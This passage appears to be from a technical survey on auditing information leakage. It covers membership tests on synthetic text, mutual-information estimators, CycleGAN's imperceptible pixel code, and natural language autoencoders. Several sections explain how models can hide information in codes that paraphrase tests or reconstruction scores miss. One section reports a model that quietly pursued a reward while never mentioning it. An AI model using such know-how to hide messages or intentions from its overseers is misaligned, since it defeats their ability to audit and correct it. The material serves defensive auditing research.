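The synthetic text clearly carried information about which markers were in the training data, and because of the coin flips, differences between the markers cannot explain this. A reader could not notice the trace. In a related run on film reviews, with 50-word markers inserted 16 times, the roughly 685,000 words of synthetic text contained an average of 29.6 of a marker's word pairs if the marker was in the training data, and 28.0 if it was not. Runs of eight words from a marker almost never appeared in either case.

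Much of what the model had memorised did not reach its output. A marker had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as from the model. Stranger markers were easier to detect from the model but harder to detect from the text, where detection fell towards chance as the markers approached random words. The model had memorised these markers, but ordinary prompts did not lead it to write anything like them. Meeus and colleagues therefore designed markers that begin like a normal record and end strangely. On film reviews, the best of these raised the AUC to 0.76, from 0.67 for fully machine-written markers of the same overall predictability. An auditor who uses only very strange markers could wrongly conclude that synthetic text is safe.

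The attacker in this experiment had unusual advantages, including knowledge of all the private data except which markers were in it. The 12 repetitions also made detection easier. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) instead inserted real records once each, concentrating on atypical ones. Without differential privacy, the best attack on these records had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83, depending on the setting. With differential privacy, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.65, and about a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage. These results are not directly comparable with those above from Meeus and colleagues, which all come from the word-pair attack rather than the best of many attacks.

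Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, train a second language model on the synthetic text and test whether it gives higher probabilities to inserted markers than to similar markers that the auditor left out. The second model can pick up slight shifts in wording and subject matter across the dataset, and it detected markers considerably better than word-pair counts did. A synthetic dataset that passes the word-pair test may therefore still reveal which records were in the training data.

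## Estimating how many bits an output carries

A membership test checks for a single bit, whether a record was in the training data. Most secrets are longer, and an auditor may want to know how much of a secret an output carries. Mutual information measures this, but calculating it requires the probability of every secret given every output, which nobody has for real text. The auditor therefore has to estimate it, usually from how well a decoder recovers the secret from the output.

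### From guessing success to bits

Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, limits how much uncertainty can remain after a guess. Let Ŝ be the decoder's guess, e the probability that it is wrong, and M the number of possible secrets. Then

H(S | Ŝ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the two terms as two questions. Someone who has the guess and wants the secret can first ask whether the guess is right, which settles h(e) bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, the secret must be one of the other M − 1 values, so at most log₂(M − 1) bits remain.

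The decoder works only from the output, and no processing of the output can add information about the secret. The output therefore carries at least as much as the guess does:

I(S; O) ≥ H(S) − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

For 16 equally likely codenames and a decoder that is right half the time, H(S) is 4 bits, h(1/2) is 1 bit, and ½ log₂ 15 is about 1.95 bits, so the answers carry at least about 4 − 1 − 1.95 = 1.05 bits. If "Falcon" has half the probability and the other fifteen names share the rest equally, H(S) is only about 2.95 bits and the bound is zero. It should be zero because a decoder that always guesses "Falcon" would also be right half the time.

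The success rate is an estimate. With 50 hits in 100 attempts, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 40%, and using 40% instead of 50% lowers the bound from 1.05 to 0.68 bits. A cautious auditor would report 0.68 bits.

### A secret of 32 random bits

Suppose the auditor flips a fair coin 32 times, puts the resulting string of zeros and ones in the prompt, and finds that a decoder gets 97% of the bits right. The bound for the whole string follows from bounds on its bits:

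H(S | Ŝ) ≤ Σ H(Sᵢ | Ŝᵢ) ≤ Σ h(eᵢ) ≤ 32 × h(0.03)

The first step holds because the uncertainty about the whole string is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its bits. The second is Fano's inequality with M = 2, where log₂(M − 1) is zero. The third holds because h is concave, so the average of h(eᵢ) is at most h of the average error. Since h(0.03) is about 0.194, the output carries at least 32 − 32 × 0.194 ≈ 25.8 bits.

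Starting from 32 bits is correct only if the secret's bits are independent and uniform, meaning that each is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the others are. If one coin flip determined all 32 bits, the output could carry at most 1 bit about the secret, however accurate the decoder. If each bit were independently 1 with probability 97%, a decoder could reach 97% accuracy by always guessing 1, without reading the output. The secret's entropy would then be 32 × 0.194 = 6.2 bits, and subtracting 6.2 bits for the decoder's errors would correctly leave zero. The secret's bits must be independent and uniform to start from 32, but the decoder's errors don't need to be independent or equally common in every position.

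The way the auditor scores the decoder also affects the bound. If the errors fall independently, the decoder gets the entire string right 38% of the time. Fano's inequality applied to whole strings then guarantees only about 11 bits, because it treats a guess with one wrong bit as if it were worthless. Scarlett and Cevher give a version that accepts near misses:

I(S; O) ≥ (1 − e) log₂(M/N) − 1

Here N is the number of secrets close enough to a guess to count as correct, and e is the chance that the true secret is not among them. If a guess counts as correct with at most two wrong bits, N is 529, the decoder succeeds 93% of the time, and the bound is about 20 bits.

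### Training a decoder to give probabilities

A decoder that gives a probability for each possible secret tells the auditor more than one that only names its best guess. Write q(s | o) for the probability it gives to secret s after reading output o. Then

I(S; O) ≥ H(S) + E[log₂ q(S | O)]

where E is the average over many secrets and their outputs. Training adjusts the decoder to give the true secret a higher probability, just as in training an ordinary classifier. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, call this a variational bound, since it replaces the unknown true probabilities with adjustable ones. The better the decoder's probabilities match the true ones, the closer the bound comes to the mutual information. If the decoder gives the right codename a probability of 1/2 after half of the answers and 1/8 after the other half, the average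 logarithm is −2, and the answers carry at least 2 bits.

An overconfident decoder can make this bound useless. Suppose it gives the right codename a probability of 99% half the time and 0.1% the other half. The average logarithm is then about −5 and the bound is −1 bit, although applying Fano's inequality to the same decoder's best guesses gives a lower bound of 1.05 bits. The auditor can use whichever bound is higher, or first use separate data to adjust the decoder's confidence.

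Overfitting can make the estimate too high. A large network can memorise which secret went with which output and so give every true secret in its training examples a probability near 1. The estimate would then come to about 4 bits even if the answers had nothing to do with the codename. To get a valid bound, the auditor has to calculate the average on new outputs with newly drawn secrets.

The formula also includes H(S), which nobody knows for a hidden prompt that a person wrote. Poole and colleagues point out that one can still compare how much information two outputs carry about the same secret, because H(S) is the same in both bounds and cancels out.

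### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

Other estimators avoid H(S) by comparing secrets paired with their own outputs to secrets paired with somebody else's. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the best known of these, MINE. It trains a network T that reads a secret and an output together and returns a single number:

I(S; O) ≥ E_true[T(S, O)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(S, O)]

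The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of secrets with their own outputs.
2. Shuffle the outputs, so that secrets and outputs no longer belong together.
3. Calculate the right-hand side of the formula from both sets of pairs.
4. Adjust T to increase the result.

The best possible T is, up to an additive constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often a pair occurs together and how often it would by chance. In tests on normally distributed data in 20 dimensions, Belghazi and colleagues found that MINE was clearly more accurate than an older method based on distances between neighbouring samples.

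The second term is hard to estimate from a sample because very rare pairs can dominate the average of an exponential. Suppose every output reveals a 32-bit secret completely, and T returns c for a matching pair and 0 for any other. About one shuffled pair in 4.3 billion matches by chance, and those rare matches keep the exact value of the formula from exceeding 32 bits, no matter how large c becomes. But a sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain no match, so the second term is zero and the estimate is c, which training can increase without limit.

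For this reason, Poole and colleagues note, MINE's estimate from a sample is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It also varies a lot from one sample to the next. A related formula, E_true[T] − E_shuffled[exp(T − 1)], gives a valid lower bound on average, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information, according to Xu and colleagues.

InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, has much lower variance. It trains a scoring function f to pick the right secret for an output from a batch of K secrets:

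I(S; O) ≥ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log₂(exp f(oᵢ, sᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(oᵢ, sⱼ)))]

The score of the true pair is one of the K terms in the sum in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. A batch of 128 gives at most 7 bits. InfoNCE would need batches of 4.3 billion to measure a fully revealed 32-bit secret. If an estimate is close to log₂ K, the true value may therefore be higher.

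Poole and colleagues constructed bounds that trade some of this bias for variance. A setting α between 0 and 1 raises the ceiling to log₂(K/α), so with a batch of 128 and α = 0.01 the estimate could reach 13.6 bits, but it would vary more at random. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes another variant of InfoNCE, which for very large batches moves between MINE's bound and the looser one with exp(T − 1). In Poole and colleagues' experiments, no method combined low bias with low variance when the mutual information was high and the batch small.

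### What a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that some of this difficulty affects every possible method. Consider any procedure that turns N pairs of secrets and outputs into a number, and that stays below the true mutual information with probability at least 99% for every distribution the pairs might come from. With 50 or more pairs, this number will then, with probability at least 96%, be no higher than

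2 ln N + 5 nats

With a hundred pairs, the procedure can guarantee at most about 20 bits, and with a million pairs, about 47. It would need about 90 trillion pairs to guarantee 100 bits.

The proof uses the fact that a sample can't show how many possibilities it came from. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 secrets and they are all different. They might be random strings of hundreds of bits, but 1,000 draws from a list of 50 million equally likely entries would also all be different 99% of the time, and each draw has only 25.6 bits of entropy. Mutual information can't exceed the secret's entropy, so a cautious procedure that uses only the sample can't guarantee much more than 25.6 bits.

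McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original theory of MINE. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate, reliable estimate. In the corrected theory, the required number grows exponentially with the range of values T can take.

An auditor who plants a secret avoids the limit, because the theorem covers only procedures that must work for every distribution. The auditor generated the secret by flipping coins, so they know it has 32 bits of entropy and don't have to infer this from the sample. They only have to put an upper limit on the uncertainty left after reading the output. An average error rate is enough for that, and ordinary sampling measures error rates well. For 256-bit secrets, if a decoder recovers 97% of the bits from 100 outputs, the lower bound on the information carried is about 206 bits, ten times what the theorem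 allows for secrets of unknown origin.

This calculation is valid only if the decoder cannot get the secret any other way, such as from a file name that contains it. Errors may cluster in a few outputs, so the confidence interval should treat the 100 outputs, not the 25,600 bits, as the independent trials.

For secrets that the auditor didn't plant, McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict the secret without the output and another to predict it with the output. The estimate is the first model's average loss minus the second's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. They argue that this method can still give meaningful estimates of large values.

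### Tests with known answers

Researchers check estimators on data whose true mutual information they know. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, generated pairs of 500-number vectors by passing ten hidden variables through random neural networks. When the vectors shared 4 bits, InfoNCE and SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the range of T, both came close to the right value with a few hundred pairs. At 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped near 7 because its batches held 128 pairs, and SMILE's overestimate grew with the dataset. SMILE stayed accurate when it was modified to also restrict how finely the network can distinguish individual samples.

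The same experiments show how overfitting develops. With 256 pairs, the estimate on the training data rose past the true 4 bits without slowing there, while the estimate on separate test data rose briefly and then collapsed. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore stop training when the test estimate peaks and report the training estimate at that point. This estimate can be good, but it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. They also repeat the calculation on smaller parts of the data, and report that the estimation failed if the results don't vary roughly linearly with the number of parts.

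The estimators' success depended on a few hidden variables carrying all the shared information. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden variables, the estimators found only part of the information, even with about 100,000 pairs. With 500 variables, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. A long secret that leaks a little through each of many words may resemble these harder cases.

In a test on pictures, each pair showed the same digit in different handwriting, with noise added to one of the two. The pictures in a pair shared only the digit, which carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

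In a wider comparison, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found no method that was best everywhere. Methods based on distances between neighbouring samples beat MINE and InfoNCE on data with few dimensions, and needed much less computation. MINE and InfoNCE handled small samples but could not measure high values. Estimators based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, could measure high values but tended to overestimate when data were scarce. On synthetic images, however, *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (2026) reports that both MINE and a diffusion-based estimator clearly underestimated high values.

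Text consists of discrete symbols, whereas most of these estimators assume continuous numbers. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) presents an estimator for discrete data and tests it on pairs of 32×32-pixel black-and-white pictures of rectangles that shared between 1 and 8 bits. Trained on 100,000 pairs, it was accurate in cases where competing methods failed. Foresti and colleagues describe earlier text benchmarks that pair passages from the same category, so that the category is all the passages share. An estimator can do well on such a benchmark by recognising the category, so a good score is little evidence that it would detect a message coded in word lengths.

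### Upper limits and low estimates

An auditor who wants to rule out a leak needs an upper limit, which the lower bounds above don't provide. The simplest one comes from counting the possible outputs. An output with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and ten such answers carry at most ten. One yes-or-no answer can raise the chance of guessing one of 16 codenames from 1/16 to at most 2/16. These limits hold for any code and any decoder, provided the auditor counts every way the output can vary. A yes-or-no answer whose timing or punctuation can also vary has more than two possible values.

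For free text the counting limit is far too generous. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 could in principle carry 1,700 bits. An auditor who can run the model and read its probabilities can do much better when there are few possible secrets:

1. Put one of the 16 codenames in the prompt, chosen at random, and let the model write a reply.
2. Calculate the probability of that same reply under each of the 16 prompts.
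3. Divide the probability under the true prompt by the average of all 16, and take the logarithm to base 2.
4. Average the results over many replies.

If a reply is four times as probable under the true prompt as on average, it contributes 2 bits. The average of these contributions estimates the mutual information itself, and its only error comes from the limited number of replies. The method doesn't use a decoder, so the estimate includes information in a code that nobody can read. If the model ignores the codename, all 16 probabilities are equal and the result is exactly zero, but only for the questions the auditor asked.

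A 32-bit secret has 4.3 billion possible values, too many to run a prompt for each. Poole and colleagues give two bounds on the number of bits that use a random sample of K secrets instead. Including the true secret in the average gives a lower bound that cannot exceed log₂ K, and leaving it out gives an upper bound. In their tests, the upper bound was badly biased and unstable when K was too small.

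Without such an upper limit, an auditor can conclude little from a decoder's low estimate. If the bound is "at least 0 bits", the output could still carry the full 4 bits, because the decoder may have missed the code. Claude-Haiku-4.5, for example, missed nearly all the word-length messages that Gemini-3.5-Flash could read.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues turn this dependence on the decoder into a definition. They start from a set V of decoders, such as all networks of a certain size. Each decoder f gives a probability to every possible secret, either after reading an output o, written f[o], or without any output, written f[∅]. Each must also have a counterpart in V that ignores the output. Usable information is then the difference between the lowest average losses that decoders in V can reach without the output and with it:

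H_V(S) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](S)]

H_V(S | O) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[O](S)]

I_V(O → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | O)

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. Usable information is never negative, and it is zero if the output is unrelated to the secret. For a planted secret of random bits, the best prediction without the output treats all strings as equally likely. If V includes that prediction, H_V(S) is the secret's true entropy. The best bound that a trained decoder from V can reach then equals the usable information for V and never exceeds the mutual information.

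For some secrets, usable information can be larger than mutual information. Suppose the secret is a random 16-bit number written twice, and every decoder in the family V predicts each of the 32 bits separately. Without the output, the uncertainty measured with these decoders is 32 bits, because they can't represent the repetition. If the output shows the whole secret, the usable information is 32 bits, although the secret contains only 16. An auditor who measures leakage against a weak blind baseline can overestimate it in the same way.

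Encrypted text is again the clearest example. Text encrypted with RSA, which uses a public key for encryption, has the same mutual information with the message's topic, for example, as the plain text does. But Xu and colleagues note that the usable information in the encrypted text is close to zero for a set V of ordinary language-processing programs.

An encrypted secret is also easier to recover when it has few possible values. If a model encrypted one of 16 codenames by a fixed public rule, a decoder could encrypt all 16 and see which result matched. This search would be infeasible for a random 256-bit secret. Encryption can even reduce the mutual information between the message and the output to zero, if the key is random, the same length as the message, and used only once. A decoder then learns nothing about the message from the output unless it also has the key.

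Usable information also depends on direction. Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the input may be very informative about the result while the result is nearly useless for predicting the input.

Because V is a limited set of decoders, a sample can give a more reliable estimate of usable information than of mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the decoders' log probabilities stay within a fixed range, the estimation error is, with high probability, at most the sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. The second depends on how flexible the decoders are, and usually shrinks at the same rate. The guarantee covers only what decoders in V can extract, so it doesn't rule out a code that a stronger decoder could read.

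The same calculation works for single outputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this version, in which an output's value is the logarithm of the probability the decoder gives the true secret after reading the output, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave before. If a reply raises the probability of the right codename from 1/16 to 1/2, its value is 3 bits. If the reply lowers the probability to 1/32, its value is −1 bit, and the decoder would have done better without it. Sorting replies by this value can show an auditor where a leak occurs.

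*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also describes a conditional version, which measures what an output adds for a decoder that already has some other information. An auditor could first give the decoder a summary of each answer's topic, then measure how much more the full wording reveals about the codename. An auditor can also compare how much usable information two readers get from the same text, which is the idea behind the steganographic gap.

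## Round trips through an image or a text, and what accurate reconstruction hides

When a round-trip test reconstructs details of the original that nobody could have guessed, the output must contain them. The test doesn't show where in the output those details are, or whether a person could see them there. This matters most when two networks learn to make the round trip together, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and they may achieve it with a code that only they can decode.

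### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN, a system from 2017, turns images of one kind into images of another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. It learns from a collection of each kind and doesn't need matching pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Training has two aims:

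- The generated images should look real. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell them from real ones, and F and G learn to fool the discriminators.
- A round trip should lead back to the start. Training therefore reduces the cyclic consistency loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖, which measures how far each image differs from its reconstruction.

Chu and colleagues then gave the system a photograph that was not in its training data, showing a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the generated map the area was plain grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. G might have inferred the roof from the visible map, but it couldn't have inferred the pattern. The researchers saw the same effect with nearly every photograph, and with systems trained on other kinds of images.

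This happened because a very faint pattern satisfies both training aims. A map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so many photographs fit the same map. If F drew an ordinary map, G could not reliably reproduce the missing details, and the cyclic consistency loss would stay high. If F drew the dots visibly, a discriminator could classify the map as fake. Faint changes could in principle also hold enough data for a compressed photograph of the same size as the map. A map of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 196,608 values, so shifting each value by one brightness level or leaving it alone could store 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes.

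When Chu and colleagues strongly increased the contrast of a generated map, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked empty. To find out whether G depended on it, they added random noise z to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

Averaged over 50 photographs, V was already near its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 out of 256 brightness levels, which is too little to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which makes whole patches lighter or darker, did little harm. Most of the photographic detail was therefore in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the visible streets and buildings. Sensitivity to noise would be weak evidence by itself, since a badly trained network can also react to noise, but it is convincing here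 because the undisturbed map led to the correct dots.

The code was too complex for an auditor to have compiled a list of patterns and their meanings. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field at two places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. But each change spread far beyond the tree's position, and when they added one to an entirely different map, G did not reliably draw a tree.

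Chu and colleagues also searched directly for maps that would make G produce a photograph of their choice. Starting from virtually any map, they could find one that looked the same but made G produce the chosen photograph, even if it showed a different place. The necessary changes became smaller as training progressed, so G was learning to respond to fainter signals while F was learning to write them. As a possible remedy, they suggest giving the map a fourth channel, alongside its three colour channels, where F could store the leftover detail openly.

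### From activations to text and back

Natural language autoencoders make a similar round trip with text in place of the map. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which one compresses its input and the other rebuilds it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out what a model represents internally but does not write. They start from an activation, which here means the hidden state at one token and one layer:

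1. Run the target model on a text and record an activation h, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and give this prompt to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only z to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h. A final linear step turns its internal state into a vector AR(z).
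4. Compare AR(z) with h.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄, and reconstructions at an average squared distance of 0.24 from the true activations. The FVE is then 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

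This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. CycleGAN had a discriminator that judged every map, but here no judge reads the explanations during training. Their readability depends mainly on how training begins. A fresh copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and describe the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next word. They trained the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 never saw an activation, so its descriptions were guesses based on the text.

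This initialisation typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes explanations, and training raises the probability of those that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately. The reconstructor improves at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities from moving too far from their initial values. FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

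In some early runs without the initialisation, the explanations turned into garbled text while FVE went up. People could not read the verbalizer's text, though the reconstructor could still use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen this in runs with the initialisation, but they think it would probably happen with enough further training. Writing quality declined steadily even in the successful runs.

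The explanations contain information that the target model uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the explanation, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. When they instead replaced the activation with the vector reconstructed from the edited text, the rhyme stayed the same. The difference between the two reconstructions captured something about the plan, but a reconstruction was not an adequate substitute for the original activation.

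A second experiment avoids the objection that adding a "mouse" vector simply makes the word "mouse" more likely. The model was told it would be rewarded for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention any particular number.

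### What the reconstruction score leaves out

FVE measures how much of the activation's variance the reconstructor recovers, and concealed information may account for very little of it. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance. Leaving this suspicion out of the explanation would lower FVE only from 0.70 to 0.69. Conversely, an autoencoder with a modest FVE may preserve the property an auditor cares about. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than two smaller Claude models, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information.

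A high FVE can also come from copying the input. Because the reconstructor consists of the target model's early layers, it could in principle recompute the activation almost exactly if the verbalizer recovered the original text and quoted it in full. The auditor would then learn nothing from the explanation beyond the text they already had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences of the input. They trained on inputs longer than the maximum explanation length, which makes it impossible to copy the whole input.

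A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) does not make the individual claims in an explanation reliable. Explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations often got the subject of a text right and the details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of such false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

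To see which claims the reconstructor relied on, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor can serve as a weak check on whether a claim is true. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The name of the wrong chronicle can still help the reconstructor because it points to Korean history, even though it misinforms a person who takes it literally.

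### Rewriting the explanations

A verbalizer could also put information into its choice of words. If it can choose between two equally natural wordings once every ten tokens, a 500-token explanation could carry 50 extra bits without a reader noticing, enough to pick out one of about 10¹⁵ messages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this with meaning-preserving rewrites. The procedure resembles adding noise to CycleGAN's maps:

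1. Have the verbalizer write an explanation, and calculate the FVE of the reconstruction.
2. Rewrite the explanation by paraphrasing it, shuffling its points, or translating it into French.
3. Give the rewritten text to the same reconstructor and calculate FVE again.
4. Compare the two values, and repeat at several stages of training.

If the reconstructor mainly depends on particular English words, translating the text into French should greatly reduce the variance it recovers. All three rewrites reduced it only slightly, and the reduction did not grow over training. This is good evidence that most of the recovered variance comes from content that survives translation.

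Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation more coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. The loss may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these rewrites remove content, so FVE would fall even if the verbalizer used no code. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that these two results can't show whether the verbalizer uses one. An auditor could retrain the reconstructor on summaries before measuring the loss, so that its unfamiliarity with short texts no longer contributed. The remaining loss would come from what the summaries left out, which would include ordinary claims as well as any code.

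Unfamiliar text can also make a paraphrase look more harmful than it is. A reconstructor trained only on explanations in one style may do worse on another style even if the original explanations contained no hidden code, so a large drop in reconstruction accuracy after paraphrasing can be a false alarm.

A small drop in reconstruction accuracy after rewriting does not rule out a hidden code. A message of a few bits might affect only a tiny share of the variance, so its loss would be indistinguishable from the small drops that the researchers observed. A code could also survive the rewriting. If the verbalizer mentioned a king whenever the model was planning to deceive somebody, a French paraphrase would mention the king too. Researchers also apply such rewrites to the reasoning that models write before answering, where they measure the model's success at its task.

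A positive control would show how much FVE should drop when a rewrite destroys a hidden message. An auditor could train a verbalizer to encode a known message in its choice of synonyms, check that a decoder can read it, and then measure how each rewrite affects the message and FVE. If paraphrasing destroyed the message but hardly changed FVE, the test could not detect messages of that size.

One proposal is to paraphrase explanations during training as well, passing each one through several unrelated models before the reconstructor reads it. The verbalizer would then get no reward for a code in its wording. It could still be rewarded for a code in its choice of claims, and a later paraphrasing test would be unlikely to find that code, because training would have favoured codes that survive paraphrasing.

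### An autoencoder that began with false statements

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, shows how well reconstruction can work with explanations that are almost entirely wrong. The researchers used Anthropic's published training code but changed the descriptions that Claude wrote for the initialisation. They told Claude to identify the important features of each text, then write related but completely false nonsense instead of stating them. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages, but it correctly quoted the text's last word, "wheat", as it almost always did.

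For comparison, the researchers trained a second autoencoder in the usual way. They tested both on 1,000 new texts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and judge them against the text. They call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true, such as the claim that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. They avoid calling the other claims false, because nobody knows exactly what an activation represents.

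| | Usual initialisation | False initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after initialisation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after initialisation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder first trained on nonsense eventually reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training made its explanations slightly more plausible and the ordinary autoencoder's much less plausible. The two FVE values alone would not have shown which autoencoder had started from nonsense.

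Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. It disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text can help it, so training can leave them in.

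The researchers offer two possible reasons why false explanations can still give accurate reconstructions. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true elements. Explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token of the text, and earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others has little effect. In a side experiment, the researchers initialised an autoencoder only on these last paragraphs, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. If this is right, the explanations carry no hidden information, because the score mostly reflects a correctly quoted word and the false statements around it contribute little.

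The other possible reason is that the false statements follow a pattern. Claude may invent different things for different texts, and the reconstructor may learn which inventions go with which kind of activation. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. The explanations would then work as a code that nobody designed. Translating the explanations into French would probably not expose the code, because the translation would contain the same false statements.

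An auditor could test which account is right by keeping the last paragraph of each explanation and replacing the others with paragraphs written for a different text. If FVE stayed the same, the false statements would be padding. If it fell by more than it does when the other paragraphs are left out of training, the false statements would carry information. The side experiment favours the padding account, since the last paragraph alone came within 0.03 of the ordinary autoencoder's FVE, but it isn't decisive because the last paragraph can also contain clues about the rest of the text.

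The result comes from one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's run on Qwen. Anthropic's explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 are more accurate. The text supports about 64% of their claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. A different model judged those claims, so the rates are only roughly comparable with the 7.6% for Qwen. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lower FVE, 0.61 against 0.70. Larger models may be less prone to a false start, but the experiment shows that the training objective does not prevent one.

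### Whose knowledge the explanation contains

An explanation can be correct even if it didn't come from the activation. Verbalizers are language models with their own knowledge, and like the inverters that recover hidden prompts, they may fill gaps with likely guesses. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of turning activations into text. They call information privileged if one can get it only by looking inside the target model, not from its input or answers.

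The first test used questions such as which currency a country has. The target model read the name of the country, and the verbalizer had to answer from the target's activations. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the question and the original text but no activations. It answered 64% of the questions correctly. LIT, which trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, also scored 64%, while Patchscopes, which needs no such training, scored 38%. Earlier work had used these questions to show that verbalizers can read activations, but a model could answer them just as well from the original text.

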